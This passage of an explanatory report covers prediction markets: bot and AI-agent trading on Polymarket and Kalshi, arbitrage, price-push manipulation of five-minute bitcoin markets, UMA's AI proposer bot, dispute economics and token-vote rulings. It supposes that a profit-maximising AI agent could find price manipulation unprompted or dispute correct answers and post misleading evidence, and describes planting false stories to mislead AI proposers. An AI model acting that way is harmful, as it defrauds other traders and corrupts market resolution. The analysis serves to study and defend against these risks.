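The CoinDesk article also says, citing LayerHub, that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets use AI agents. It doesn't explain how LayerHub could tell an AI agent from a fixed-rule bot, and the claim doesn't seem to be traceable any further. Two months earlier, *The Great Prediction War* (Noda, 2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, said that AI agents executed over 30% of all *trades*. A few busy wallets can make 30% of trades, but 30% of wallets would mean hundreds of thousands of accounts.

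The best available count, from Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), contradicts the claim about wallets. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, examined 1.65 billion trades made by 2.3 million wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. It classed a wallet as machine-run if, in any month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 12,685 wallets, about 0.5% of the total, met both conditions, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded.

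This test misses slow programs. A Polystrat agent that places a few bets a day would look like a person. But the 30% claim would require about 700,000 wallets with AI agents, nearly all too slow for the test to catch, and nobody has produced evidence of them. The test also doesn't detect AI. A wallet that trades every second around the clock is almost certainly automated, but its program may just compare two prices.

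So the claim about wallets doesn't hold. The figure for trades is too low if it refers to automated trading, and unsupported if it refers to AI trading. The account that paid the most fees in Bitquery's data, swisstony, made 5.7 million trades. Its daily average was higher than the first-quarter total for all Polystrat agents.

Crypto projects also use the label "AI agent" loosely. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveys more than 1,900 projects tagged as AI, with a focus on agents that invest. Most of these agents don't carry out trades autonomously. Developers said that the great majority of agents were "basic API integrations", even on platforms where over 17,000 had been launched. Median user returns were negative on every platform surveyed, although these users mostly held tokens tied to agents and weren't betting on events.

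### Results with real money

Zhang and colleagues chose the models for their trial beforehand and reported every result, so the trial is more useful than the vendors' figures. It ran on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026 and on Polymarket from 9 February.

| Model | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket | Winning bets on Polymarket | Trades on Polymarket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.09% | 10.5% | 95 |
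| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | −1.85% | 71.4% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.42% | 43.5% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.68% | 33.3% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.81% | 14.3% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 0.00% | none settled | 0 |

No model made money on either exchange. On Polymarket, the model with by far the best hit rate (71.4%) had one of the worst returns, while GLM-4.7 lost nine bets out of ten and nearly broke even. The model with the best hit rate made only 18 trades, so its rate means 5 wins out of 7 or 10 out of 14, too few to separate skill from luck.

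Zhang and colleagues suggest that the losses on Polymarket were smaller because the models could choose their own markets, or because prices there were more favourable. But returns are a percentage of the whole account, so a model that bets little can't lose much. The researchers also tested four newer models for three days with simulated money, and one gained 6% on Polymarket. Simulated trading fills every order, though, including the many that would find no buyer or seller in a real market.

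The researchers found no link between how much a model searched and how well it did. The models that did better were more often right in their first bet on a market, and they added money to positions that later won. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since, so the results are a weak guide to what an agent could earn today.

Bots in general aren't winning either. Bitquery found that machine-run wallets lost about $470,000 before fees and $2.8 million after fees in markets that both opened and resolved between 11 and 19 August. About 34% of them finished ahead, compared with 38% of other wallets. The 38% is close to the figure for Polystrat that Minarsch presented as proof of an advantage over humans. However, Bitquery's data cover only nine days.

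Machines accounted for 55% of the money in the last 15 minutes before a market settled, but only 16% when more than a week remained. An AI agent that takes minutes to read the news can't compete on speed in the fastest markets. Minarsch sees more promise in small, obscure questions that people don't bother to research. That is plausible, but traders can't win much money in small markets.

### Arbitrage

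Arbitrage, such as buying a Yes and a No when the pair costs less than $1, requires no forecast. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) measured how much money traders had made from arbitrage on Polymarket, using 86 million executed orders in markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. To find completed arbitrage, they grouped each account's purchases within windows of about an hour and compared what the account had paid for a full set of outcomes with the set's guaranteed payout.

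Traders had made about $39.6 million, with around $10.6 million coming from pairs of Yes and No shares in a single question and $29 million from markets with several possible outcomes. The best strategy in those markets was buying No on every outcome. Suppose an election has three candidates whose Yes shares cost 50, 35 and 21 cents, or $1.06 in total. The three No shares then cost $1.94. Two candidates must lose, so the No shares pay $2 and the trader makes 6 cents.

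A third kind of trade, which might seem better suited to language models, relies on logical links between separate markets. For example, if a candidate wins by five points, that candidate has also won. The researchers used a language model to look for such links among 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election. It marked 1,576 pairs as dependent, of which 13 remained after an automatic check and a manual one. Traders had made about $95,000 from those 13, or a quarter of one percent of the total. Nearly all the money came from trades that a simple bot can find by adding up prices. However, the search covered only a small part of Polymarket, and the model was weak by current standards, so it may have missed other links.

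The ten most successful accounts made about a fifth of the total, and the top account made $2 million in just over 4,000 transactions. Saguillo and colleagues call the behaviour of some large accounts bot-like but don't identify any as AI agents.

Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time. With the fee from the tram example, buying a Yes share and a No share at 49 cents each would cost about 2 cents in fees, which is the entire profit. A trader can avoid the fee by posting offers and waiting, but may then buy one share and never get the other.

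Trading as a whole is even more concentrated. In *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026) analysed 1.14 billion trades made by 3.1 million wallets from November 2022 to August 2026. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the total amount traded, with each trade counted for both the buyer and the seller. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every wallet trades the same amount and approaches 1 when a single wallet does all the trading, was 0.962.

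These figures measure how much a wallet trades, not how much it holds or earns. A bot that buys and sells the same $100 all day can rank above someone with a single $50,000 bet. If one person runs many wallets, control of the trading is more concentrated than the figures show. Only three of the 100 wallets that traded the largest amounts were also among the 100 active in the most events, so there seem to be at least two kinds of heavy trader.

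### Pushing the bitcoin price

In Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin markets, some traders appear to have done better by changing the outcome than by predicting it. Until August 2026, these markets settled by comparing a single reading of a Chainlink price feed at the start with another at the end. The feed combines prices from many exchanges, but traders quickly close gaps between them, so someone who moves the price on the largest exchange, Binance, can move the feed too.

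Suppose bitcoin is slightly below its starting price just before the close, and Up shares cost 5 cents. A trader buys 20,000 of them for $1,000, then buys $2 million of bitcoin on Binance in the last few seconds. If this lifts the price to its starting level, the shares pay $20,000. If the price then falls back and the trader sells the bitcoin at a loss of 0.05%, including exchange fees, that costs another $1,000. At a total cost of $2,000, the plan breaks even if it works one time in ten.

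Dai and colleagues found strong signs of this in trading data from Binance and Polymarket. After the five-minute market launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50% from its level before such markets existed. In periods when the outcome was still close to even, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the price movement in these close periods reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if the buyers had no real news about bitcoin.

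The researchers then selected the 10% of periods with the largest final burst relative to normal trading, without using the outcome or the Polymarket price. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance and the burst went against that side, it lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary periods.

The evidence fits poorly with the innocent explanation that market makers, who quote prices to both sides, were buying bitcoin to cover their risk. When an outcome is nearly certain, a small move in bitcoin barely changes the value of the shares, so there is little risk to cover. Market makers would also probably buy gradually as their exposure grew, but almost all of the buying came at the end.

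Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators. Over two months, these wallets together made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The wallet count is weaker evidence than the reversed outcomes, because the researchers chose wallets that had traded in at least five of the suspicious periods and made at least $2,000 in them. This selection guaranteed that the group would show profits, and some of its members may just have been lucky. However, the group barely broke even in ordinary periods, which is evidence against luck.

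The paper mainly proposes making the markets longer or settling them on an average price. Its mathematical model shows why length helps. Each bitcoin order before the final push comes from someone who knows which way the price should go, with probability π, or otherwise from someone trading at random. After an even number n of these orders, a push is worthwhile only if buys and sells have balanced exactly, leaving the price at the dividing line. The chance of this is C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2), where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of buys and sells. If π is 0.4, the chance is 42% after two orders, 10% after ten and 3% after twenty. The data fit this pattern. In Polymarket's fifteen-minute markets, the rise in the final seconds was only about 7%, and the price didn't fall back afterwards.

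Polymarket switched to a 60-second average in August, so a push in the last ten seconds could move the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. In the 79 days before the switch, when a large burst of bitcoin trading went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 27% of the time. In the 79 days after the 60-second average took effect, it lost 2.5% of the time, close to the 2% in ordinary periods. The researchers looked for traders who spread their push over the full minute and found little sign of them. They also suggest closing at a random moment, capping positions, or taxing bitcoin trades made in the settlement window.

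The study does not connect these wallets to AI agents. The strategy depends on speed and simple arithmetic, so a fixed-rule bot would be enough to run it. An AI agent with an account on each exchange and an instruction to maximise profit might find the same strategy without anyone suggesting it, but the study contains no evidence that this has happened.

### When a trader can influence the answer

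The tram market's outcome depends on people whom a trader can try to influence, not on a price feed. Suppose an agent holds 20,000 No shares when someone proposes Yes. Each percentage point it adds to the chance of a No resolution raises the expected value of its shares by $200. A dispute that adds four points is therefore worth $800, more than the entire $750 bond. An agent with 100 shares would gain only $4 from the same dispute, so it has no financial reason to risk the bond unless it is fairly sure of winning.

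Large traders therefore have the most reason to check proposed answers, which helps the market when they are right. They also have the most reason to challenge correct answers that would cost them money, to propose an answer before the facts are clear, or to post misleading evidence. An agent instructed only to maximise the value of its account has the same reasons. Some of the token holders who vote on a dispute may also own shares in the market.

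## AI agents proposing and disputing answers

An agent can make money from a market's resolution without holding shares in it. It can propose answers for the reward, or dispute other people's wrong answers and collect part of their bonds. The work is repetitive and comes at all hours, which suits a program. But an agent that proposes answers earns only a few dollars for each correct one and can lose $750 on a wrong one.

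### UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot

The best-documented AI proposer is the Optimistic Truth Bot, which UMA started in March 2025 to follow Polymarket questions and work out how each should resolve. In *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot*, UMA (2025) explains that the first version sent a single query to Perplexity, an AI search service. This version sometimes invented facts and was slow on bitcoin prices and baseball scores. UMA then added a program to check the answers, which reduced the number of invented facts but couldn't help when Perplexity had missed the right source. UMA therefore added a solver that writes code to fetch data directly.

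The finished bot has three layers. A router classifies each question as being about prices, sports or something else. It sends price and sports questions to the code-writing solver and open-ended questions to Perplexity, or uses both if it is unsure. It also tracks each solver's speed, reliability and cost, and picks the cheapest one that can answer the question.

For a bitcoin question, the code-writing solver produces a short script that gets the price from the exchange Binance and converts the time zone. For a baseball game, the script queries a sports data service. Each script runs for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment with limited memory. Perplexity instead searches news, PDFs and social media, and must give a direct answer with citations. A filter then deletes any sentence without a link, so every remaining claim has a source, though the source may not support it.

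The third layer, the overseer, checks the answer's format and dates, looks for weak reasoning, and compares the answer with the market price. If it rejects the answer, it sends the router a reason and a suggested fix, such as adding a missing citation, and the router adds these to the next prompt. After four failed attempts, the overseer marks the question "too early", and the bot waits five minutes before starting again.

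In the Arden tram market, Perplexity might find the local paper's report of the mayor's ride and answer Yes. A good overseer would notice that the answer ignores the rule about invitation-only rides and ask for another search. But the answer could pass every check of format, dates and links, so catching the error depends on a language model reading the rules carefully.

### The price as a check on the answer

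The overseer also rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite outcome. UMA's reason is that traders will often notice bad data, such as a faulty price from Binance. The rule is usually sensible. If prices this lopsided are right 97% of the time, the solver is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the solver would be right in only 37% of the cases where the two disagree.

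But those are the cases where traders most need an independent answer, and the price is partly a forecast of what the oracle will decide. On 1 July, Yes shares in the tram market might still cost 88 cents because traders expect voters to count the afternoon of ticket sales. The overseer could then reject the bot's No answer even if the bot had good evidence for it. Someone with a large Yes position could also block a No by buying Yes shares whenever the price fell below 85 cents, which needn't cost much in a market with little trading.

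Retrying also makes the system more likely to accept a wrong answer when the price is wrong, because the price check rejects every right answer but lets a wrong one through. If the solver has a 95% chance of being right on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, over four attempts and 87% over ten rounds of four. The real risk is probably lower, because repeated attempts tend to give the same answer and the overseer has other checks. Still, it would be safer to hand such a conflict to a person than to keep asking the model.

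UMA was also considering using the price to decide when to run the bot. At the time, it ran only after a person had proposed an answer, which meant that evidence probably existed.

### Results from 2025

The bot had processed more than 3,000 markets by June 2025. *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025) reports that it was right about 78% of the time overall, and 95% of the time on markets that resolved Yes or No. Its accuracy was 99.3% on sports and asset prices, where it could query a data service.

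The bot did worst on "mention markets", where traders bet on what a speaker will say, such as how often Donald Trump will say "steel mill" at a rally. It had to find the right video, get a transcript and count the words, and the transcripts were often poor. It got 72% of these markets right, excluding those that resolved "too early".

UMA attributes the gap between 78% and 95% to the bot holding back when it couldn't fully support an answer. A proposer who holds back unnecessarily misses only the chance of a reward, while one who answers Yes too early loses the whole bond. The published figures don't separate these two mistakes, so they can't show how much money the bot would have lost. The test also relied on human proposers to decide when to look for an answer. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

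### Have AI agents posted bonds?

The Optimistic Truth Bot had no money at stake in 2025. It published its recommendations on X while people submitted the real proposals. UMA hoped to connect it to the oracle once it became more accurate, but doesn't appear to have announced doing so. In its documentation, UMA encourages others to write bots that propose answers, but it doesn't supply them.

Valory's *Market Resolver* (2026) is a clearer example. It is the published code for an AI agent that finds unanswered questions on Omen, where Omenstrat trades, asks an AI service for an answer, and submits it with a bond through Reality.eth. The agent also challenges other people's answers when they differ from its own, unless they come from an address its operator trusts. It handles one market at a time, in cycles of three to five minutes. Valory doesn't seem to have published how often the agent has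 posted bonds or how often its answers were right.

By default, the agent's first bond is 0.01 xDAI, a token worth about a dollar, and the agent never posts a bond above 0.04 xDAI. This cap limits the agent's losses but gives the market little protection against a wrong answer. Each rival answer must at least double the bond, so an opponent can meet the agent's 1 cent with 2 cents, the agent can post 4, and the opponent can post 8, at which point the agent gives up. The opponent has then posted a total of 10 cents, and its answer stands unless someone else bids higher or pays an arbitrator for a ruling.

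When someone reverses the agent's answer, the agent immediately challenges the reversal, reusing its old verdict. This avoids paying for another verdict, but the opponent may have new evidence. Valory also makes the Omenstrat trader and a service that creates Omen markets. If the trader and the resolver rely on similar models, the same misreading could move the price and then settle the market.

### How accurate a proposer has to be

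If r is the reward, b is the bond and q is the chance that the answer stands, proposing is profitable on average when qr is greater than (1 − q)b, or when q is greater than b/(b + r). With the $2 reward in the first tram example, the threshold was 99.7%. *Reducing Proposal Disputes Through a Dual-Token Proposal Structure*, a post on UMA's forum from June 2025, gives the reward as $5 for a $750 bond, which lowers the threshold to 750/755, or 99.3%.

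The table applies these amounts to UMA's accuracy figures, assuming the proposer answers every question and loses its bond for every mistake.

| Whose accuracy | Chance of being right | Average result per proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic Truth Bot, mention markets | 72% | −$206.40 |
| Optimistic Truth Bot, all markets | 78% | −$161.10 |
| Optimistic Truth Bot, markets that resolved Yes or No | 95% | −$32.75 |
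| Optimistic Truth Bot, sports and prices | 99.3% | −$0.29 |
| 37 experienced proposers, mid-2025 | 99.7% | +$2.74 |

At 95% accuracy, a thousand proposals would lose $32,750. Even the bot's best category falls slightly short of breaking even.

A real proposer would do better by answering only when it was sure. But it would have to distinguish a 99.5% chance of being right from a 98% chance, and it would learn the difference only slowly from its own record. An agent that is right 98% of the time loses about $10 per proposal on average, yet it has a 13% chance of making no mistakes in its first hundred proposals.

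An answer can also stand because nobody checked it, so the formula rewards accuracy only if disputers check answers. If they missed about 87% of its mistakes, a proposer with 95% accuracy would break even.

Only one proposal can fill each request, so agents also compete to be first. Suppose an agent is 99.5% sure of its answer now and would be 99.9% sure in ten minutes. Proposing now is worth $1.23 on average, and proposing later is worth $4.25 if no one else has proposed by then. Waiting is therefore better if the agent has at least a 29% chance of still being first. With such a small reward, a well-designed agent should wait unless its rivals are very fast.

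### What a disputer can win

A disputer puts up a stake b equal to the proposer's, and if it wins, it gets that stake back plus a share s of the proposer's. If its chance of winning is w, disputing is profitable on average when the expected gain, wsb, is greater than the expected loss, (1 − w)b. This means w must exceed 1/(1 + s).

According to UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, the version of the oracle that Polymarket uses deducts a fixed fee from the loser's stake and gives the winner half of the rest. The usual $750 stake is made up of a $500 bond and a $250 fee, so the winner gains $250 and needs a 75% chance of winning to break even. Some markets require a stake of only $500, which reduces the gain to $125 and raises the threshold to 80%. Polymarket tells users that the winner gets half the loser's bond, which would put the threshold at 67% if no fee were deducted.

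UMA withholds the rest to stop dishonest proposers from escaping the penalty. If the winner took everything, a proposer who saw an honest dispute coming could dispute the answer first from another wallet and lose nothing. Under the actual rule, a proposer who does this still loses $500 of the $750, but the honest disputer gets no reward.

Disputing is hard to automate because most proposals are correct. *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (UMA, 2025) reports that people disputed about 1.3% of proposals. Suppose 100 proposals out of 10,000 are wrong, and an agent judges each one correctly 95% of the time. It will win $23,750 by disputing 95 wrong answers and lose $371,250 by disputing 495 right ones. To break even, it could dispute only about 0.3% of the correct proposals.

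Those 495 unfounded disputes would also each delay a market and add a question for token holders to decide, and UMA counted 420 voters in its recent votes. Someone could file that many disputes deliberately. Forcing a vote on a market's current answer takes two disputes, so an attacker who wrongly challenged 100 markets twice each would lose $150,000. That loss probably deters vandals, but it won't stop a faulty agent whose owner isn't monitoring it.

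### Right answers that lost money

A proposer can lose the bond by submitting a correct answer too early. In July 2025, a Polymarket trader called GeopoliticsWizard submitted 40 proposals one minute after a NASCAR race ended, one for each driver's market. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*, other users challenged all 40 about ninety minutes later because the trader hadn't waited for the post-race inspection. The inspection confirmed the winner, but the proposals had still come too early. The two sides had posted $60,000 in bonds over a group of markets with about $10,000 at stake. PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution* counts 43 proposals, including some by a second trader, and the two traders had risked $32,250 to earn $215.

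People made these proposals, but a program without a rule about inspections would make the same mistake sooner. UMA's 2025 bot could get scores within seconds of a game ending, so its waiting rule mattered as much as its data. A fan in the stadium could still propose the result before the data service updated, which limited the bot's speed advantage.

In August 2026, someone exploited an automated proposer's speed by creating 7,605 copies of Polymarket questions on UMA's oracle in about fifteen hours. The proposer answered 88 of them. Its owner described the incident in a forum post titled *Request to refund 37,875 USDC.e burned by self-disputing 86 poisoned requests*. The owner calls the proposer a bot and doesn't mention a language model.

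The questions were word-for-word copies of real ones, with an extra address at the end that made the oracle treat them as new. The 88 that reached the bot offered no reward and had a challenge window of a billion seconds (31.7 years). The copies arrived before the originals or in the same second, and the bot kept only one request per market, so it missed the real questions.

The bot had put $55,250 into the trap. Because the windows wouldn't close until 2058, the owner could recover any money sooner only by disputing the bot's own answers. The owner posted another $54,250 to dispute the answers to 86 of the questions, and calculated that $37,875 of the combined stakes would go to UMA's treasury. A stranger saw the owner's disputes of the other two answers waiting in the public queue and disputed those answers first. The owner asked UMA's token holders for a refund.

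All 86 answers matched how the real markets later settled. A language model reading the questions would have done no better, because the text describing each market was genuine. A rule against windows longer than a week would have avoided the whole loss. The owner has since changed the bot to start from Polymarket's own list of questions, which a forger can't add to.

### Who checks the answers

The same bot handled 4,247 genuine requests that week, or about one every two and a half minutes. Polymarket's sports questions had challenge windows of 10, 15 or 30 minutes at the time, although UMA's documentation generally advises against windows shorter than two hours. Nobody could check all these requests by hand, so the system needs automated disputers about as much as automated proposers.

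Disputers may not earn enough to cover the cost of checking answers. If 0.3% of answers are wrong and each successful dispute earns $250, checking earns an average of 75 cents per proposal. A disputer that spends a dollar on each check will lose money even if it never makes a mistake and has no competitors. One that spends 5 cents can make a profit, but only one disputer can win each reward, so five equally fast disputers would earn an average of 15 cents each per proposal before costs. These earnings fall as proposers become more accurate.

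Cheaper models could make it worthwhile to check many more answers. But disputers built on similar models may all miss the same mistake, and a proposer built on one of those models may have made it. Large traders will still check the answers that affect them, but small markets have few large traders.

Disputers can also profit by causing the mistakes they catch. UMA found that some people encouraged newcomers to propose wrong answers and then disputed them. With a $750 stake, the disputer made $250 from each victim. Someone could do the same to an AI proposer by publishing a false story where the agent is likely to read it. There is no documented case of this, but it would require only planted text, which already misleads other agents. An agent could repeat the mistake until its wallet is empty, whereas a human newcomer may give up after losing $750 once.

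### The proposer whitelist

UMA responded to bad proposals by restricting who could make them. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a separate version of the oracle for Polymarket, called the Managed Optimistic Oracle, and UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August 2025. It lets Polymarket change the bond and challenge window for each question and choose which addresses may propose answers. Changing the contract requires signatures from both Polymarket and Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. Anyone can still dispute an answer, and token holders still decide disputes.

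The first whitelist had 37 addresses. To qualify, an address needed at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and an accuracy above 95%, although The Block reported that the list also included staff of Risk Labs and Polymarket. These addresses had made 96% of all proposals in that period and were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. The comparison slightly overstates the whitelist's advantage, because UMA used the same three months to choose the addresses and to measure their accuracy.

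The results after the change are better evidence. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% between August and the first month of enforcement, which began on 5 September. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a different mix of markets may explain part of the drop. It also omits wrong answers that nobody challenged, because those become the official result.

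UMA loosened the entry rule in October, and the list grew to 156 addresses and then to 177 in November 2025. That seems to be the latest published count, though UMA's interface shows the current list. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* now requires an address to have made at least five proposals in the past six months, on Polymarket or its rival Predict.fun, with an accuracy above 95%. Risk Labs updates the list every month and makes the final decisions. It removes proposers who time their answers by watching other people's pending transactions. According to PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist*, most Polymarket questions now accept proposals only from listed addresses.

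Critics objected that this limited reporting to a small group. PolymarketGuide's *Criticisms* collects their arguments, including that small markets would take longer to settle, that the first list included several bad actors, and that unclear rules caused more disputes than newcomers did. One user complained that most of the listed addresses were bots. A suggested alternative was to remove the "Propose Resolution" button from Polymarket's pages, since newcomers used it and bots didn't. That would probably have stopped many careless proposals without excluding anyone who knew how to use the oracle directly.

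Lee Poettcker of Risk Labs replied that the listed addresses were already making nearly all the proposals, that Polymarket had asked for the whitelist, and that about 40 proposers was a lot compared with other blockchain oracles. UMA's main defence is that anyone can still dispute. This responds well to the fear that insiders will submit false results, as long as outsiders keep checking, but it helps less with the fear of delay, because an outsider can't dispute an answer that nobody has proposed. PolymarketGuide's *What Changed?* also warns that people may check less carefully when they see a listed address, and that voters may favour an experienced proposer over an unknown disputer.

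The whitelist doesn't exclude AI agents. UMA says the whitelist selects for accuracy and isn't meant to limit proposals to known or trusted parties. PolymarketGuide's *The Proposer Whitelist* estimates that many of the original addresses were partly or fully automated, but the addresses are anonymous, and there is no evidence of how many, if any, used a language model.

An agent can qualify by answering questions that are open to everyone, but five proposals are a weak test. An accuracy above 95% then requires getting all five right, which an agent with 80% accuracy will do about a third of the time. Someone who ran ten such agents from ten addresses could expect about three to qualify, at a cost of around $7,500 in lost bonds. Risk Labs could remove them once their mistakes brought their accuracy below 95%. Before then, however, one of them could propose a false answer in a market with millions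 of dollars at stake, and the question would go to UMA's voters only if someone disputed the answer.

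## The token vote and the disputes it has decided

In the Arden tram market, holders of staked UMA tokens now have to decide whether one afternoon of ticket sales counts as regular service. Each voter's gain or loss depends on whether enough other voters give the same answer.

### From the dispute to the ruling

To vote, a holder first stakes tokens by locking them in UMA's voting contract. Each staked token carries one vote. Withdrawing tokens takes seven days, during which the holder can't vote with them. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* describes the wait as a defence against manipulation, because if voters force through a false answer, the token's price should fall before they can sell.

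Voting runs in 48-hour cycles. A dispute that arrives during one cycle waits for the next, according to Polymarket Guide's *Voting*, so the Arden vote could start at once or up to two days later. In the first 24 hours, each voter submits a hash of their answer, which is a string of characters computed from the answer and a secret number, so that nobody else can work out the answer. Voters can change their answers as often as they like until this phase ends. In the second 24 hours, they reveal their answers, and the contract checks each one against its hash. Unrevealed votes don't count.

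UMA's *FAQs* state that a result is valid only if voters cast at least 5 million tokens and 65% of all staked tokens back the same answer. If the vote misses either threshold, the question moves to the next cycle. UMA's *DVM 2.0* adds that a question becomes eligible for deletion after four such failures, which lets voters remove spam by ignoring it.

The 65% threshold is the one that matters in practice. UMA pays stakers a combined 0.155 tokens a second, or about 4.9 million a year, and estimates their yearly return at about 17%. If both figures are current, holders have staked about 29 million tokens, and an answer needs nearly 19 million to win. The threshold is a share of all staked tokens, including those whose owners don't vote, so absent voters make it harder for any answer to win.

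Suppose the Arden vote barely reaches a result. The last column shows the effect on someone with 10,000 staked tokens, worth about $5,100 at the May 2026 price of 51 cents.

| Choice | Tokens behind it | Effect on a voter with 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No (wins with 65.5% of the stake) | 19 million | Gains 5.3 tokens |
| Yes | 4 million | Loses 10 tokens |
| Too early | 2 million | Loses 10 tokens |
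| Did not vote | 4 million | Loses 10 tokens |

UMA takes 0.1% of a voter's stake for each wrong or missed vote and divides the proceeds among the winners in proportion to their stakes. If W is the winners' total stake and L is everyone else's, a winner with stake s gains 0.001 × s × L/W. When nearly everyone agrees, L is small and winners gain almost nothing from the penalties. Most of their income comes from the 17% they earn for staking, regardless of how they vote.

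UMA originally set the penalty for missing a vote so that someone who missed every vote would lose about as much as they earned. At a penalty of 0.1% per vote and a return of 17%, that takes about 170 missed votes a year. But *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's, counted 354 UMA votes tied to Polymarket in March 2026. A holder who missed all of them would have lost about 30% of their tokens in that month.

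To avoid this, a voter has to decide roughly 11 questions a day, each with its own rules and evidence. That is a good reason to follow someone else's judgement or let someone else vote. UMA allows bots to vote but doesn't provide them. An AI agent could do the reading, though there is no public evidence that one has voted with staked tokens.

### Paid to agree

UMA's design relies on what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, now often called a Schelling point. It is the answer people choose when they can't confer but want to match one another. Two people who must meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place might both go to Grand Central Station. Voters who want to give the same answer about who won a football match will name the actual winner, because they all know the others can look up the score.

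UMA says that "voters are incentivized to vote with the majority". The truth affects a voter's pay only through its effect on other people's votes. Suppose an Arden voter with 10,000 tokens believes that No is right but gives Yes a 60% chance of winning. With the rewards and penalties above, voting No would cost them on average about 3 tokens (about $1.50) more than voting Yes. A conscientious voter can easily afford a penalty this small, but it also does little to stop a dishonest voter who has money in the market.

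The vote should therefore produce the correct answer when the facts are public, the rules are clear and voters expect one another to follow the rules. When the rules are unclear, a voter who wants to win has to guess how the largest holders read them. Sealed votes are meant to make this guessing harder, but a large holder can still announce a choice, and the debate on Discord is public.

This happened in a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that he and Xi had spoken about the Iran war, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it. On 29 March the Yes price began climbing, and it eventually reached 96.5 cents. Devor found no new reports of a conversation. The price seems to have risen because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a Yes on Discord. Polymarket then declared that there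 was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No.

The voters who switched may have found Polymarket's reading convincing, or they may have expected everyone else to follow it. UMA pays them the same in either case. A year earlier, DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* described a screenshot in which a token holder admitted voting against their own view of a market. Several people told the outlet that voters follow whichever answer seems to have momentum. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, replied that voters expect "a den of snakes" and that this encourages them to vote their own beliefs.

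Most disputes don't test the system this hard. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA rulings from before June 2026.

| Ruling | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.93% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.77% |
| No | 640 | 19.26% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.05% |

Many "too early" rulings are easy. If someone proposes a winner five minutes before the game ends, voters only need to compare the time of the proposal with the time the game ended. That helps explain why the winning answer got at least 95% of the vote in 26 of the 30 disputes that DL News checked. Votes would also be this lopsided if everyone copied the largest holders, so the margins alone aren't enough to establish that the rulings were right.

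Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects that many, perhaps most, cases that reach a system like UMA or Kleros have no focal point at all, because the parties would settle to avoid the cost if the right answer were obvious. This describes contract disputes better than typical Polymarket disputes, where a disputer profits from a stranger's obvious mistake and has no reason to settle. The objection is much stronger for markets where a large sum depends on the meaning of a word, which are also the markets that have caused the most anger.

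### The Ukraine mineral deal

No AI agent is known to have proposed an answer, disputed one or voted in the mineral deal market or the four markets described after it.

In March 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Liu and colleagues put the trading volume at about $7 million. Volume counts a share each time it trades, so it can be much larger than open interest, the money tied up in outstanding positions. The two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement when someone proposed resolving the market to Yes. Another user disputed the proposal, and the question went to UMA's voters, who ruled Yes.

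A trader known as 50-Pence told DL News that he had made the proposal. He argued that the US Treasury secretary had said on television that there would be a deal the next day, and that the deal's later collapse didn't undo the announcement. This argument is weak because the market was about an agreement, not an announcement, and the promise of a deal the next day is evidence that there wasn't one yet. With time left before the deadline, the right ruling was "too early", which is the ruling UMA's voters give most often.

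According to a pseudonymous investigator, the wallet that made the proposal had bet $200,000 on Yes. If so, the typical $750 bond was tiny compared with the bet. A person with direct knowledge told DL News that the proposer deliberately chose a weekend, when fewer people were watching. Others then allegedly flooded UMA's evidence channel with messages urging a Yes. 50-Pence denied cheating or contacting token holders.

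Polymarket blamed voting power, calling the ruling an "unprecedented" governance attack by a UMA "whale", or very large holder, according to a report in The Block that Liu and colleagues cite. The two accounts could both be true, since a large holder's tokens count directly towards the 65% and a flood of messages can persuade smaller holders that Yes is going to win. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

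### Zelensky's suit

The mineral deal ruling contradicted the facts, but the dispute over Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes was about the meaning of the word "suit". Traders were betting on whether the Ukrainian president would wear one before July 2025, and the rules left the answer to a consensus of credible reporting. At a NATO summit in June, he wore a dark jacket and trousers, which everyone could see in the photographs.

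Yes holders pointed to news organisations that had called the outfit a suit. No holders said it was a variation on his usual military style and that the press had not reached a consensus. The market resolved No.

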